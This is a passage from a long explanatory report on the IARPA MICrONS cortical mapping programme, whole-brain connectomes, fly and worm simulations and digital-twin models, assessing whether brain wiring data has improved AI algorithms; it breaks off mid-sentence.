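The US government has already funded a version of what Astera and Markowitz propose. The Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) programme produced the cubic-millimetre map of mouse cortex. It was run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for American intelligence agencies. IARPA funded the brain mapping to help build software that could recognise patterns as well as human analysts do. MICrONS is therefore the most direct test so far of whether brain data yields AI algorithms.

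### What IARPA asked for

IARPA invited proposals in January 2015, and the winning teams started work in 2016, sharing about $100 million over five years. IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) Program* (2015) set the goal of "reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain" and listed three abilities the resulting software should have: one-shot learning (recognising a category from a single example), unsupervised clustering (sorting unlabelled data into groups) and scene parsing (working out what a picture contains). Each of the programme's three phases was to end with a machine-learning test. The software would first have to judge whether things were similar, then generalise and classify, and finally recognise objects despite changes in their appearance.

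Jacob Vogelstein, the programme's first manager, explained in *New funding opportunity* why a tiny piece of cortex might be enough. Many theories, he said, hold that the cortex processes information in stages, each in its own area, and that every stage represents data, transforms it and learns in the same way. If so, a well-chosen fragment would contain evidence of the whole method. This is close to Mountcastle's argument for a repeated basic circuit. Vogelstein added that researchers knew a fair amount about single neurons and very large populations, but much less about circuits of hundreds to tens of thousands of neurons, where he expected to find the missing computations.

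In Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*, he also said that anyone who turns a theory of the brain into working code has to make millions of choices, mostly by guesswork, and that measurements from real cortex would narrow them down. The agencies would then get software that could learn from scarce data, such as "a single example of a cyber attack".

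IARPA hired three teams. David Cox's group at Harvard planned to film neurons in rats while the animals learned to recognise objects, then map the same tissue with an electron microscope. Tai Sing Lee led a team at Carnegie Mellon University, whose share Spice (2016) puts at $12 million. Lee and the geneticist George Church had the riskiest plan. They would give every neuron its own DNA sequence, chemically join the sequences of connected cells, and read off the wiring with a sequencing machine. Andreas Tolias of Baylor College of Medicine led the third team, with the Allen Institute and Princeton University. *Unlocking the secrets of the brain's intelligence to develop smarter technologies* (Gutierrez, 2016) reports that Baylor's contract was worth $21 million. The Allen Institute received $18.7 million.

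The third team produced the well-known map of a cubic millimetre. IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, as archived in December 2020, no longer listed Carnegie Mellon as a main contractor, and by January 2022 IARPA had removed Harvard from the list too. The published map therefore shows what one of the three approaches could do, but not Cox's, which was built around animals learning a task.

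### From a living mouse to a wiring map

The Baylor researchers operated on 31 mice to put glass windows in their skulls, shortlisted eight, and picked one young male for the full procedure. His excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, carried the gene needed for calcium imaging. Bae and colleagues describe the steps that followed.

In March 2018 the mouse stood on a treadmill with his head fixed and watched videos while a microscope filmed his visual cortex. Each of the 14 sessions lasted about 84 minutes, with 64 minutes of ten-second clips from films, sports footage and a virtual environment, and 20 minutes of artificial moving patterns. The researchers repeated six of the clips ten times per session to tell a neuron's reliable responses from noise. A camera recorded his eye, because brain activity while his eyes were closed wouldn't be a response to the video.

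Each session covered only a few thin planes of tissue, so the team built up the full volume over about a week, recording roughly 8,000 cells per session on average. The 75,909 recorded neurons were never all imaged at once, so nobody can compare the moment-to-moment firing of two cells filmed on different days.

The Allen Institute then removed the tissue, stained it and cut it into nearly 28,000 slices over 12 days. Staff watched the machine in shifts around the clock, because losing several slices in a row could make it impossible to follow fibres across the gap. They had to stop to change the knife, which left the block in two parts, with about 35 and 65 per cent of the usable slices.

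At Princeton, artificial neural networks aligned the electron-microscope images, marked the boundaries of cells and joined the pieces that seemed to belong together. Another network detected synapses and identified the cell on each side. People checked it by marking 8,611 synapses by hand in small samples. The network found 89 per cent of them, and 96 per cent of its detections were real. If those rates hold throughout the block, the network's 524 million detections include about 20 million false ones, and it missed about 60 million real synapses.

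The software traced most dendrites accurately, but it often lost the thinner axons, so people had to correct them. By September 2024, proofreaders and error-correcting programs had made more than a million edits, all in the larger part of the block. Only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, less than 2 per cent of the 84,035 that the team had separated from their neighbours, and many of those axons were still incomplete. An axon takes 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week. At that pace, one person would need roughly 300 to 3,000 years to finish the rest.

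Finally, the researchers had to find each filmed neuron in the wiring map. Experts marked 2,934 landmarks visible in both sets of images, mostly cell bodies and branching blood vessels, and used them to line up the two volumes. They then matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Two automatic methods agreed on the match for 29,620 neurons. Where experts had also matched the neuron, these agreed matches were right 89 per cent of the time.

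### Why the published counts differ

News reports and scientific papers give a confusing range of totals for this piece of tissue. Most of the figures below come from Bae and colleagues, but the estimate of 60,000 comes from *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, a companion paper about a model trained on the recordings.

| Published count | What it covers |
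|---|---|
| 115,372 | Cell bodies detected over all 14 sessions, with many neurons counted more than once |
| 75,909 | Estimated number of different neurons recorded, all excitatory |
| More than 200,000 | Cells of every kind in both parts of the block, including non-neuronal support cells |
| 144,120 | Cell nuclei in the larger part only |
| 84,035 | Neurons separated from their neighbours |
| About 60,000 | Excitatory neurons with a reconstructed shape |
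| 524 million | Synapses detected in both parts |
| 337 million | Synapses detected in the larger part only |

Some accounts, including GeekWire's, give 523 million synapses, which is the sum of the rounded figures for the two parts. IARPA's summaries mention 100,000 neurons, a round number that also appeared in the 2016 plans. Most questions about how wiring relates to activity can be studied only in the much smaller number of neurons that have been filmed, matched and proofread.

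### Which neurons connect

Earlier studies of small patches of visual cortex had found that neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect. The main result about wiring comes from *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, in which Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) tested this pattern across several layers and areas. They started from 148 neurons with hand-corrected axons and 4,811 recorded neurons that received synapses from them.

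The researchers first needed to measure how similarly neurons responded. The mouse had seen only six clips often enough for a direct comparison, so they trained a digital twin, a model that predicts each neuron's responses, and ran it on 250 new clips. Two neurons counted as similar if their predicted responses rose and fell together. The researchers got the same main results from the real recordings.

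Nearby neurons often respond alike, and an axon can only form synapses with cells it reaches, so connected cells might look similar just because they are neighbours. To control for this, Ding and colleagues compared each neuron's partners with bystanders, cells whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of its axon without forming a synapse. Bystanders were plentiful, since an axon in the primary visual cortex formed only about one synapse for every millimetre it ran alongside the dendrites of possible partners.

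A neuron's responses were most similar to those of the cells it formed synapses with, less similar to those of cells its axon passed near without connecting, and least similar to those of cells its axon never approached. This held within and between visual areas, including for feedback connections from higher visual areas to the primary one. Similarity in the features two neurons responded to, such as a particular pattern or texture, predicted whether they formed a synapse, while similarity in the part of the visual field they responded to mostly predicted only whether the axon came close.

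Some of these tendencies are very weak. Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.032 between the similarity of two connected neurons and the size of their synapse, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Similarity would then explain about 0.1 per cent of the variation in size. The significance level they give for the same 6,608 pairs implies a correlation nearer 0.12, so one of the figures may be a misprint, but even 0.12 would explain little more than 1 per cent. Either correlation is too weak to predict the strength of a particular connection.

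The researchers also found that neurons receiving signals from the same cell resemble one another more than the first rule predicts. They simulated a network in which similarity between pairs was the only influence on wiring. In three of the four types of connection they examined, the real groups of target neurons were more alike than the simulated ones. The wiring seems to have some organisation above the level of pairs, though the researchers don't yet know what produces it.

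Inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, are also more selective in their connections than many people assumed. Different types connect to different kinds of cell. Clay Reid of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that they are "certainly not on-off switches for the entire circuit".

Ding and colleagues' own experiment suggests that AI engineers may not need to do anything with the like-to-like rule. They trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify simple images. After training, similar units had become more strongly connected, and units that shared an input had become more alike, as in the mouse. Cutting the connections between similar units hurt performance more than cutting equally strong connections at random. So the pattern is probably useful, but standard training produced it without brain data.

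### What reached machine learning

At the start of the project in 2016, Tolias said the best way to check a principle from neuroscience was to see whether machines built on it "actually solve real-world problems". His team included four machine-learning specialists whose job was to turn the findings into new kinds of network.

According to IARPA's *MICrONS* (2022), the programme showed in mid-2019 that a "neurally informed algorithm can outperform the state of the art", and its contractors eventually delivered pattern-recognition algorithms that handled noise better in difficult visual scenes. But IARPA doesn't identify the algorithms, the tests or the size of the improvement. Nor does it say whether the algorithms could learn from one example or sort unlabelled data, two of the abilities it had asked for. In January 2022, after the contracts had ended, IARPA still "expected" human-like performance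 rather than reporting it.

A 2019 paper from the Baylor team, *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, gives an idea of what the gain may have been. The researchers recorded thousands of neurons in mice looking at natural scenes, then trained an image-recognition network to sort pictures partly as those neurons did, which made the network more robust. Brain data did improve an AI system here, but the data were activity recordings, and the work needed no wiring map.

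The big map probably didn't contribute much to any algorithm IARPA tested, because it came too late. IARPA had planned for each round of experiments to improve the next round of software, with only the first phase relying on existing literature. But the team didn't record its mouse's brain activity until 2018, and it released the data in July 2021, when the IARPA project formally ended, according to MICrONS Explorer's *About the MICrONS Project*. The researchers had an earlier map, but it covered only about 0.003 cubic millimetres. At the 2021 release, GeekWire reported that the "final step" of interpreting the network was still to come. The programme therefore ended before it could properly test its central idea.

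In a later attempt, *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) used nearly 12,000 matched neurons from the MICrONS mouse to set up recurrent networks, whose units feed signals back to one another. They compared 11 designs on three simple decision tasks, such as judging which way a noisy pattern is moving, and trained each design 20 times. One of the two best designs, which combined all the kinds of brain data, averaged 98.5, 88.0 and 95.1 per cent correct on the three tasks. Several designs that lacked some or all of the brain data stayed near chance on two of them.

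This result is the most encouraging one for the wiring map's supporters, but only modestly so. Most of the improvement came from initial weights based on which neurons had been active together, which can be measured without an electron microscope. The neurons' real positions helped somewhat, and the connectivity-based part of the method had smaller effects that varied by task. Scrambling which neuron received which weights made no significant difference. The comparison networks were also weak, remaining near chance on simple tasks. Shakiba and colleagues would have a stronger case if their design beat a well-tuned conventional network on a difficult task.

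In *BioNIC*, Prasanth and Tivnan (2026) followed the wiring more literally. They built an image classifier that allowed connections between its layers only where a column of MICrONS neurons had them, and it identified the emotion in photographs of faces 59.8 per cent of the time. They describe this as comparable to conventional models, but also cite a score of 71.2 per cent for the winner of a 2013 competition on the same set of photographs. The result shows that a network can learn under these constraints, but not that the constraints help.

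One reason MICrONS has done little for machine learning may be that brain maps don't provide the kind of facts AI engineers need. *Crossing the Cleft* (Chance, Aimone and colleagues, 2020) argues that neuroscientists mostly describe what a circuit's parts are, whereas engineers need to know what the circuit does. The paper is about neuroscience and AI in general, but it came from Sandia National Laboratories, which helped IARPA test the MICrONS software. A new type of inhibitory cell is no use to an engineer until someone can explain what it does. On this view, the hardest part of the work would remain even after the map was finished. The mathematician David Mumford expected the same in 2016, when he told Scientific American that he admired the plan to collect the data but found the idea of transferring it to artificial networks "a little more far out".

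### Tools and companies

The programme's tools have had a much wider effect than its algorithms. The team wrote software that lets many people correct a huge map at once, and programs that automatically find and fix common tracing errors. Besides the fruit fly team, researchers mapping a fragment of human cortex used MICrONS tools, according to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. The same article traces NIH's current effort to map a whole mouse brain back to MICrONS. Several of these tools use machine learning, so AI has clearly helped brain mapping.

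The companies are harder to assess. Markowitz, who took over MICrONS from Vogelstein, argues in The Transmitter that the 12 companies spun out of it were worth far more than the government put in. The $350 million from their sales is about three and a half times IARPA's $100 million. He doesn't name the companies, but one is probably ReadCoor, which IARPA lists as having joined the Church group's part of the programme. ReadCoor made instruments that read genetic sequences inside intact tissue, and the biotechnology company 10x Genomics bought it in 2020 for $350 million.

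That price equals Markowitz's total for all 12 spin-outs. If he counts ReadCoor, its sale accounts for nearly everything they have earned from sales. ReadCoor's technology came from Church's laboratory, which had published the basic method in 2014, before MICrONS began. The technology doesn't rely on any principle of how brains compute. The sale is a fair argument that ambitious biology can pay for itself.

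### Did MICrONS meet its aim?

John Ngai, who directs the NIH BRAIN Initiative, gives the most favourable official view. MICrONS began with the question of whether learning how the brain learns could improve AI, and he writes that the answer is now "closer to 'yes'". However, his examples are discoveries about cell types, circuits and vision, and he says only that the work "will likely" inform AI models. Markowitz told the Allen Institute that the 2025 papers were a "watershed moment for neuroscience" and validated IARPA's approach, but he didn't mention a new algorithm either.

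The project deserves the praise as neuroscience. In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons as an example of an impossible request. Bae and colleagues have produced what they call a first draft, and anyone can use it. Some participants thought from the beginning that this would be enough. Jeff Lichtman of Harvard, who was to do the electron microscopy for Cox's team, told Scientific American that no result would be a failure, because nobody had seen the brain in such detail before. That is a reasonable standard for exploration, but MICrONS promised a "quantum leap in machine learning" and has to meet a stricter one.

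By that standard, the public evidence points to a modest gain in robustness, which came from recordings. No publicly known algorithm depends on the wiring map. AI has since gained some of the abilities IARPA wanted, but by other means. Large models can now learn many new tasks from a handful of examples, mainly because of the transformer, more data and more computing power.

Supporters of brain mapping can fairly reply that it is too early to judge. The main papers appeared only in April 2025, most axons still need correcting, and Reid says that checking every connection "will need advances in machine learning". A complete map might reveal patterns that don't show up in a few hundred neurons. But proofreading won't supply everything IARPA asked for, because IARPA also wanted the brain's learning rules and this mouse was only watching videos. Ding and colleagues think their results fit the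 old idea that neurons that fire together strengthen their connections, but a map of a single moment isn't enough to test it.

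## Wiring maps of whole brains and the simulations built on them

Many of the axons in the block of mouse cortex that MICrONS mapped belong to neurons elsewhere in the brain, so for many synapses, proofreading can't reveal which cell is sending the signal. A map of a whole brain includes nearly every sending and receiving cell. Researchers can also test such a map by simulating its connections on a computer, stimulating the simulated senses, and checking whether the resulting activity matches the animal's.

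### Complete and unfinished maps

John White and colleagues published the first complete connectome of an animal, the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986, after about 15 years of work. Zanichelli and colleagues recount that the laboratory's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the job, so the team traced neurons through printed micrographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 contacts between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which let electrical current pass directly from one neuron to the next. The map combined pieces of five animals, so it describes a typical worm rather than an individual one.

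Jain and Lichtman point out that in 2021 researchers finished eight worm connectomes after two years of work, about forty times the original pace. Comparisons between worms then showed that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age and sex, even though the neurons that touch each other are mostly the same.

In October 2024 FlyWire, a consortium based at Princeton University, published a wiring map of the brain of one adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In September 2026 Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a map of a male's central nervous system in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Their map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the senses through the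 brain and out towards the muscles. MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that took part, reports in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* that the map has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report 125 million synapses and call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

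The male map has a fifth more neurons than the 2024 female map but about two and a half times as many synapses. The male map's nerve cord can't account for all the extra synapses, so the two teams' software probably counts synapses differently.

No vertebrate brain has a finished wiring map yet, but the maps of two larval zebrafish are close. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (Petkova, Herrera and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-day-old fish with more than 40,000 neurons labelled as excitatory or inhibitory. The other fish is more valuable for testing theories, because researchers filmed its brain activity before slicing the brain. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes this project, a collaboration with Harvard and Google. The proofreaders expect to spend about 35 person-years on the map, and outside laboratories can already request a draft.

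Mouse mapping is much further behind. The MICrONS block is about 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain, and NIH is funding a scan of roughly 3 per cent by 2028.

| Animal and tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | About 300 | About 5,000 chemical | Complete; about ten later maps |
| Female fly, brain | 139,255 | Over 50 million | Complete |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 125 million | Complete |
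| Zebrafish larva with cell-type labels | Over 180,000 cell bodies | 30 million | Imaged and traced by software; proofreading unfinished |
| Zebrafish larva with recorded activity | About 140,000 | No published total | Draft available; proofreading unfinished |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of cortex | 84,035 separated by software | 524 million | Mostly not proofread |
| Human, 1 mm³ of cortex | About 16,000 | No comparable total | 104 neurons fully proofread |

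Some researchers think more maps would now be more useful than bigger ones. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind FlyWire, is building a service for smaller, comparative projects, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Comparing maps matters for finding general principles because a single map can't show which features a whole species shares and which are unique to one animal.

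### What a mouse brain would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about $5 million in total. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, would cost $7 billion. To map it for $30 million, which a single donor could afford, the cost per neuron would have to fall about another 230-fold, to 43 cents.

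Even $7 billion may be too low, because a mouse neuron is much larger than a fish's or a fly's and has many more branches. Max Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to proofread a fly neuron. For the 139,255 neurons of the female fly, that comes to 23 to 35 years of full-time work, which fits the 33 person-years the project actually took. A mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, at a cost of about $1,000. At that rate, proofreading a whole mouse brain would take 1.4 million person-years and cost $70 billion.

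In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation that funds health research, gave a lower estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading and $200 million to $300 million for imaging. Proofreading accounts for most of the cost in both estimates, so attempts to cut the cost usually start there.

Software for tracing neurons has already improved a great deal. Google's flood-filling networks start from one pixel inside a neuron and repeatedly add neighbouring pixels that seem to belong to the same cell, but they tend to break long, thin axons into pieces. PATHFINDER, which Google released in 2025, proposes ways to join the pieces. It uses a neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to score how closely each result resembles a real neuron, including how it branches and curves, and rejects joins that would produce an implausible cell.

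Schons reports that PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Applying that reduction to Wellcome's figures would bring the cost of proofreading down to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. Better tracing software alone can't bring the total down to $30 million, because electron microscope imaging would still cost several times that much.

Expansion microscopy could make the imaging cheaper by replacing electron microscopes with ordinary light microscopes. Light microscopes can also record colour, which makes possible another solution to the tracing problem.

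E11 Bio's PRISM method labels each neuron so that software can match its fragments. It gives neurons genes for a random selection of harmless marker proteins. The proteins spread through the whole cell, and researchers stain them with fluorescent antibodies after expanding the tissue. Each cell's combination of proteins serves as its barcode. If each protein is either present or absent, ten proteins give 1,024 possible barcodes and twenty give about a million. When software finds two pieces of axon on either side of a damaged slice, it can compare their barcodes and join them if they match. It can also use barcodes to separate two touching cells that it has mistakenly fused. Barcodes don't have to be unique across the brain, because most tracing errors involve cells that are close together.

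*Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (2025) explains why older labels were inadequate. Microscopes can't distinguish enough fluorescent colours for neighbouring cells to have different ones. DNA and RNA barcodes, the kind that George Church's team planned to use in MICrONS, are varied enough but don't fill the cell, so they don't reveal its shape.

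E11 Bio (2024) expected PRISM to make whole-brain maps at least 100 times cheaper, which would cut the cost of a mouse map from $7 billion to at most $70 million. PRISM and PATHFINDER mostly reduce the same proofreading, so their savings don't multiply. The evidence so far is also small-scale. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in mouse hippocampus, where barcodes made the tracing of labelled neurons more accurate. Mapping a whole brain would require barcodes in nearly every neuron and reliable staining through hundreds of cubic millimetres. Researchers also have to add the barcode genes while the animal is alive, so the method is of little use for donated human brains.

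Schons believes these advances together make a mouse connectome possible in about five years for $100 million. Later in the same essay he gives a higher estimate of low hundreds of millions for the first mouse and tens of millions for each one after it, once somebody has paid for the microscopes. The higher figure is more believable for a first attempt. A $30 million mouse connectome is plausible, but probably only as the second or third.

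### Running the fly's wiring diagram

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for models that reproduce the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs, and call the rest simulations. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. Anyone who wants the brain's algorithm needs the internal causes, because a program can produce the same output in a different way from the brain.

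The best-known attempt to run a complete wiring map is a model of the fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. They used the FlyWire connectome and made almost everything else as simple as possible. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks the charge it has gathered, and fires a spike when the total passes a threshold. All the neurons have the same threshold, the same leak and the same delays. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

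*w*ᵢⱼ = *c* × *s*ⱼ × *n*ᵢⱼ

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*. The sign *s*ⱼ is +1 if neuron *j* excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, and software infers it from the appearance of the synapses in the electron micrographs. The constant *c* is the same for the whole brain. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that Shiu's team found its value by trial and error and fitted nothing else.

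The researchers then switched on the neurons that taste sugar and followed the activity through the brain. Futurism quotes their finding that the model accurately predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. The model also reproduced a grooming circuit, in which touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae activate the cells that make a fly brush its antennae clean. Since the model treats all neurons as identical, the pattern of connections and their signs must have carried most of the information.

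But feeding and grooming are close to reflexes, with fairly direct pathways from a sense organ to a movement. Futurism also says that the model predicts motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy, but that figure can't describe the fly's behaviour as a whole. Schons notes that the simulated fly doesn't fly, court or learn, and that most of its brain was silenced to keep it from interfering with the feeding response.

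Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used knowledge of a circuit's purpose as well as its wiring. They built a network of 64 types of neuron from the fly's visual system, with connections set by the connectome, and trained it to detect motion by adjusting the unknown properties of the cells and synapses. The trained network predicted how neurons in the real motion pathway behave. This result is better than Shiu's in one respect, because it covers the intermediate steps of a computation as well as its input and output. But the researchers had to know in advance that the circuit detects motion, and nobody can specify the task that precisely for most of the mammalian cortex.

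The fly is also an unusually favourable case. Mineault points out that brains are very similar from one fly to the next and that their wiring determines much of what their neurons do, whereas learning has a larger role in the mammalian cortex. His example is a ring of neurons that acts as a compass. Activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, and the connections explain why. The repeated wiring behind the compound eye resembles a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across a whole image. However, AI engineers were using convolutional networks long before anyone had mapped a fly's brain.

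### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walked towards a piece of banana, stopped to clean dust from its antennae, and began to eat. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company presented this as a complete brain emulation connected to a body. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest and calls the work an integration of existing models.

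The brain is the Shiu model, and Shiu worked on the project. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints developed by researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The program passes information between the two every 15 milliseconds. It activates the taste neurons when the virtual legs touch sugar, and the touch neurons of the antennae in response to virtual dust. It then reads a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two of these control steering, one sets walking speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding.

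Separate controllers trained to imitate real flies, not the wiring map, turn each command into steps. Eon chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should affect a movement variable such as turning speed. A fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from its brain to its body, and this interface leaves out nearly all of them. Eon also feeds the output of Lappalainen's visual model into the simulated brain, but describes the result as somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does.

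Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. The comparison is fair, but it means that the walking, the most lifelike part of the video, is no evidence about the connectome. The virtual fly in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* has no wiring map, yet it walks, flies and steers by sight, controlled by an artificial network trained on recordings of real flies. A better test of Eon's fly would be to shuffle the connections in its brain and see how much its behaviour changed, but the company's account doesn't include one.

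The release of the male fly map in September 2026 led to many more demonstrations, including simulated fly brains that seemed to play the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't run a full loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said that the system had overlearned one song and couldn't play others. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the strengths of its connections until it produced the desired behavior. Mineault writes that in such cases "the connectome is beside the point".

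As with the image classifier built on MICrONS wiring, success in these games shows only that the wiring didn't prevent learning. To show that the wiring helped, the designers would have to compare it with random wiring of the same size and density, trained the same way. Eon says its results aren't proof that structure alone can reproduce the fly's full behaviour. It adds that a wider range of behaviours will probably need more learning and more functional data.

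### Why nobody has emulated the worm

The worm should be the easiest animal to emulate, because it has about 300 neurons and researchers have had its wiring diagram for forty years. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, so computing power isn't the obstacle.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has built a simulated worm that crawls. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals go only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't react to what it touches or smells. Measurements exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, and the developers filled the gaps with values from other species. BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in 2024, also sends sensory signals back to the neurons. Its 136 detailed neurons drive 96 muscles, and the worm zigzags towards a simulated source of food. The team hadn't measured the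 strengths of the synapses, so it adjusted them until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. Many different sets of strengths might have matched those recordings equally well.

The missing measurements are hard to make. Most of the worm's neurons probably respond with small, gradual changes in voltage rather than spikes, and existing sensors struggle to detect these changes. A crawling worm also swings its head and twists its body so fast that software loses track of individual cells. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons.

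The wiring diagram is also a poor guide to where signals go. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and watched how the others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, they found that signals often took routes the anatomy didn't predict. This is mainly because neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides that drift to other cells. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors. No simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides yet.

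Jain and Lichtman attribute part of the difficulty to evolution. A nervous system accumulates chance changes over millions of years, some ingenious and some clumsy, so it may not have a simple design to recover. If this is true of a worm's 300 neurons, it is a reason to doubt that a much larger brain will yield a short, general algorithm. However, the worm might be a misleading example, because a small animal can use each neuron for a special purpose, whereas a large cortex has to grow from a limited number of genetic instructions and may need more repetition.

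Supporters of emulation reply that it has never been properly tested on the worm. Schons argues that the worm's neurons are in some ways harder to record than those of larger animals, and that critics who cite the failure to emulate it overlook this. He is right about the recordings, but his argument also implies that a complete wiring map wasn't enough and that researchers still had to measure what the neurons do.

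Building bigger simulations doesn't solve this problem. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation is an achievement in computing, but it contains much less knowledge about a brain than a good map of a fly's brain does.

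### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons. Mineault writes that a faithful simulation would also need details such as the current that each synapse passes, its delay, and the electrical properties of every cell. Gap junctions are often missing from connectomes too, because many electron-microscope images aren't sharp enough to show them reliably. The Shiu model worked without these details because synapse counts are a good enough substitute in some fly circuits. Researchers don't yet know which other circuits this is true of.

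Neuromodulators are a harder problem. They help make a hungry fly react differently to sugar than a well-fed one does. Eon's simulated fly responds the same way every time because the model has no hunger, arousal or memory. Even with expansion microscopy, researchers can't tell from a dead brain how much dopamine was present at a given moment.

The wiring maps are weakest on plasticity, which matters most for AI. The Shiu model's connection strengths never change, so it can't learn. A connectome has come closest to explaining learning in the elephantnose fish, which senses its surroundings with electric pulses. Part of its hindbrain learns to predict the sensations its own pulses cause, so that the fish can ignore them. In September 2026 a team led from Columbia University combined a wiring map of this region with other data. Januszewski and Jain, whose group helped to make the map, call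 the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain.

This is good evidence that connectomes can help researchers discover how brains learn. But the static map didn't reveal the learning rule by itself. Physiologists had studied the circuit for decades, had already measured how its synapses change, and knew what the circuit was for. The map then showed how the parts fitted together. Researchers don't have comparable knowledge of cortex, and still disagree about both its learning rules and its purpose.

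Few datasets combine wiring and activity from one animal, which would show how much of a neuron's behaviour its connections explain. MICrONS produced one for a fragment of mouse cortex, and the zebrafish project is doing the same for a whole brain. *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain* (Chen, 2026) describes filming the fish while it swam against moving patterns, reacted to flashes of light and gave up when its efforts had no effect. The team can now look up the activity and connections of most of the fish's neurons. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, though Schons expects later fish to be much cheaper.

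Even these data may not determine a unique model, because two neurons can be active together for many reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to stimulate and silence cells as well. They also propose learning how structure relates to function in worms, flies and fish, where both can be measured, and then using that knowledge to infer the activity of a mouse brain from its wiring and molecules. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly neglected. It assumes that rules learned in fish also hold in mice, whose cortex has no close counterpart in fish. The zebrafish data should soon give a first indication of how well such inference works within one species, but laboratories that use the draft have agreed not to submit papers before December 2027.

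## Recordings of brain activity and models that predict it

Wiring maps leave out most of what neurons do from moment to moment, and recordings supply some of what is missing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings, which combines the number of neurons recorded with how often instruments sample them, has risen about a hundredfold since 2008. Researchers can't find an algorithm by looking at tens of thousands of traces, so they increasingly train an artificial network to predict the recordings and then study the network. Ding and colleagues used this kind of network, called a digital twin, to compare neurons in the MICrONS mouse.

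### How researchers build a digital twin

Researchers record an animal's neurons while showing it many different things, usually videos. They then train a network to predict the activity of every recorded neuron at every moment from the same videos. They leave some videos out of the training and use them to test the network.

The network has a large core, which all the neurons share, and a small readout for each neuron. The core turns the video into features such as edges, textures and movements. Each readout takes the features at one location in the image and adds them up, using its own set of weights. This design needs much less data, because each readout contains only a few hundred numbers and the core is trained on all the neurons at once. If visual cortex works in much the same way in all mice, researchers can train a core on some mice, freeze it, and fit only the smaller parts to a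 new mouse.

Scoring the predictions is complicated because neurons are noisy. The same clip never produces exactly the same response twice, so even a perfect model of the clip's effect wouldn't match the recording. Researchers therefore repeat some clips, average the responses and estimate how much noise remains. The score is

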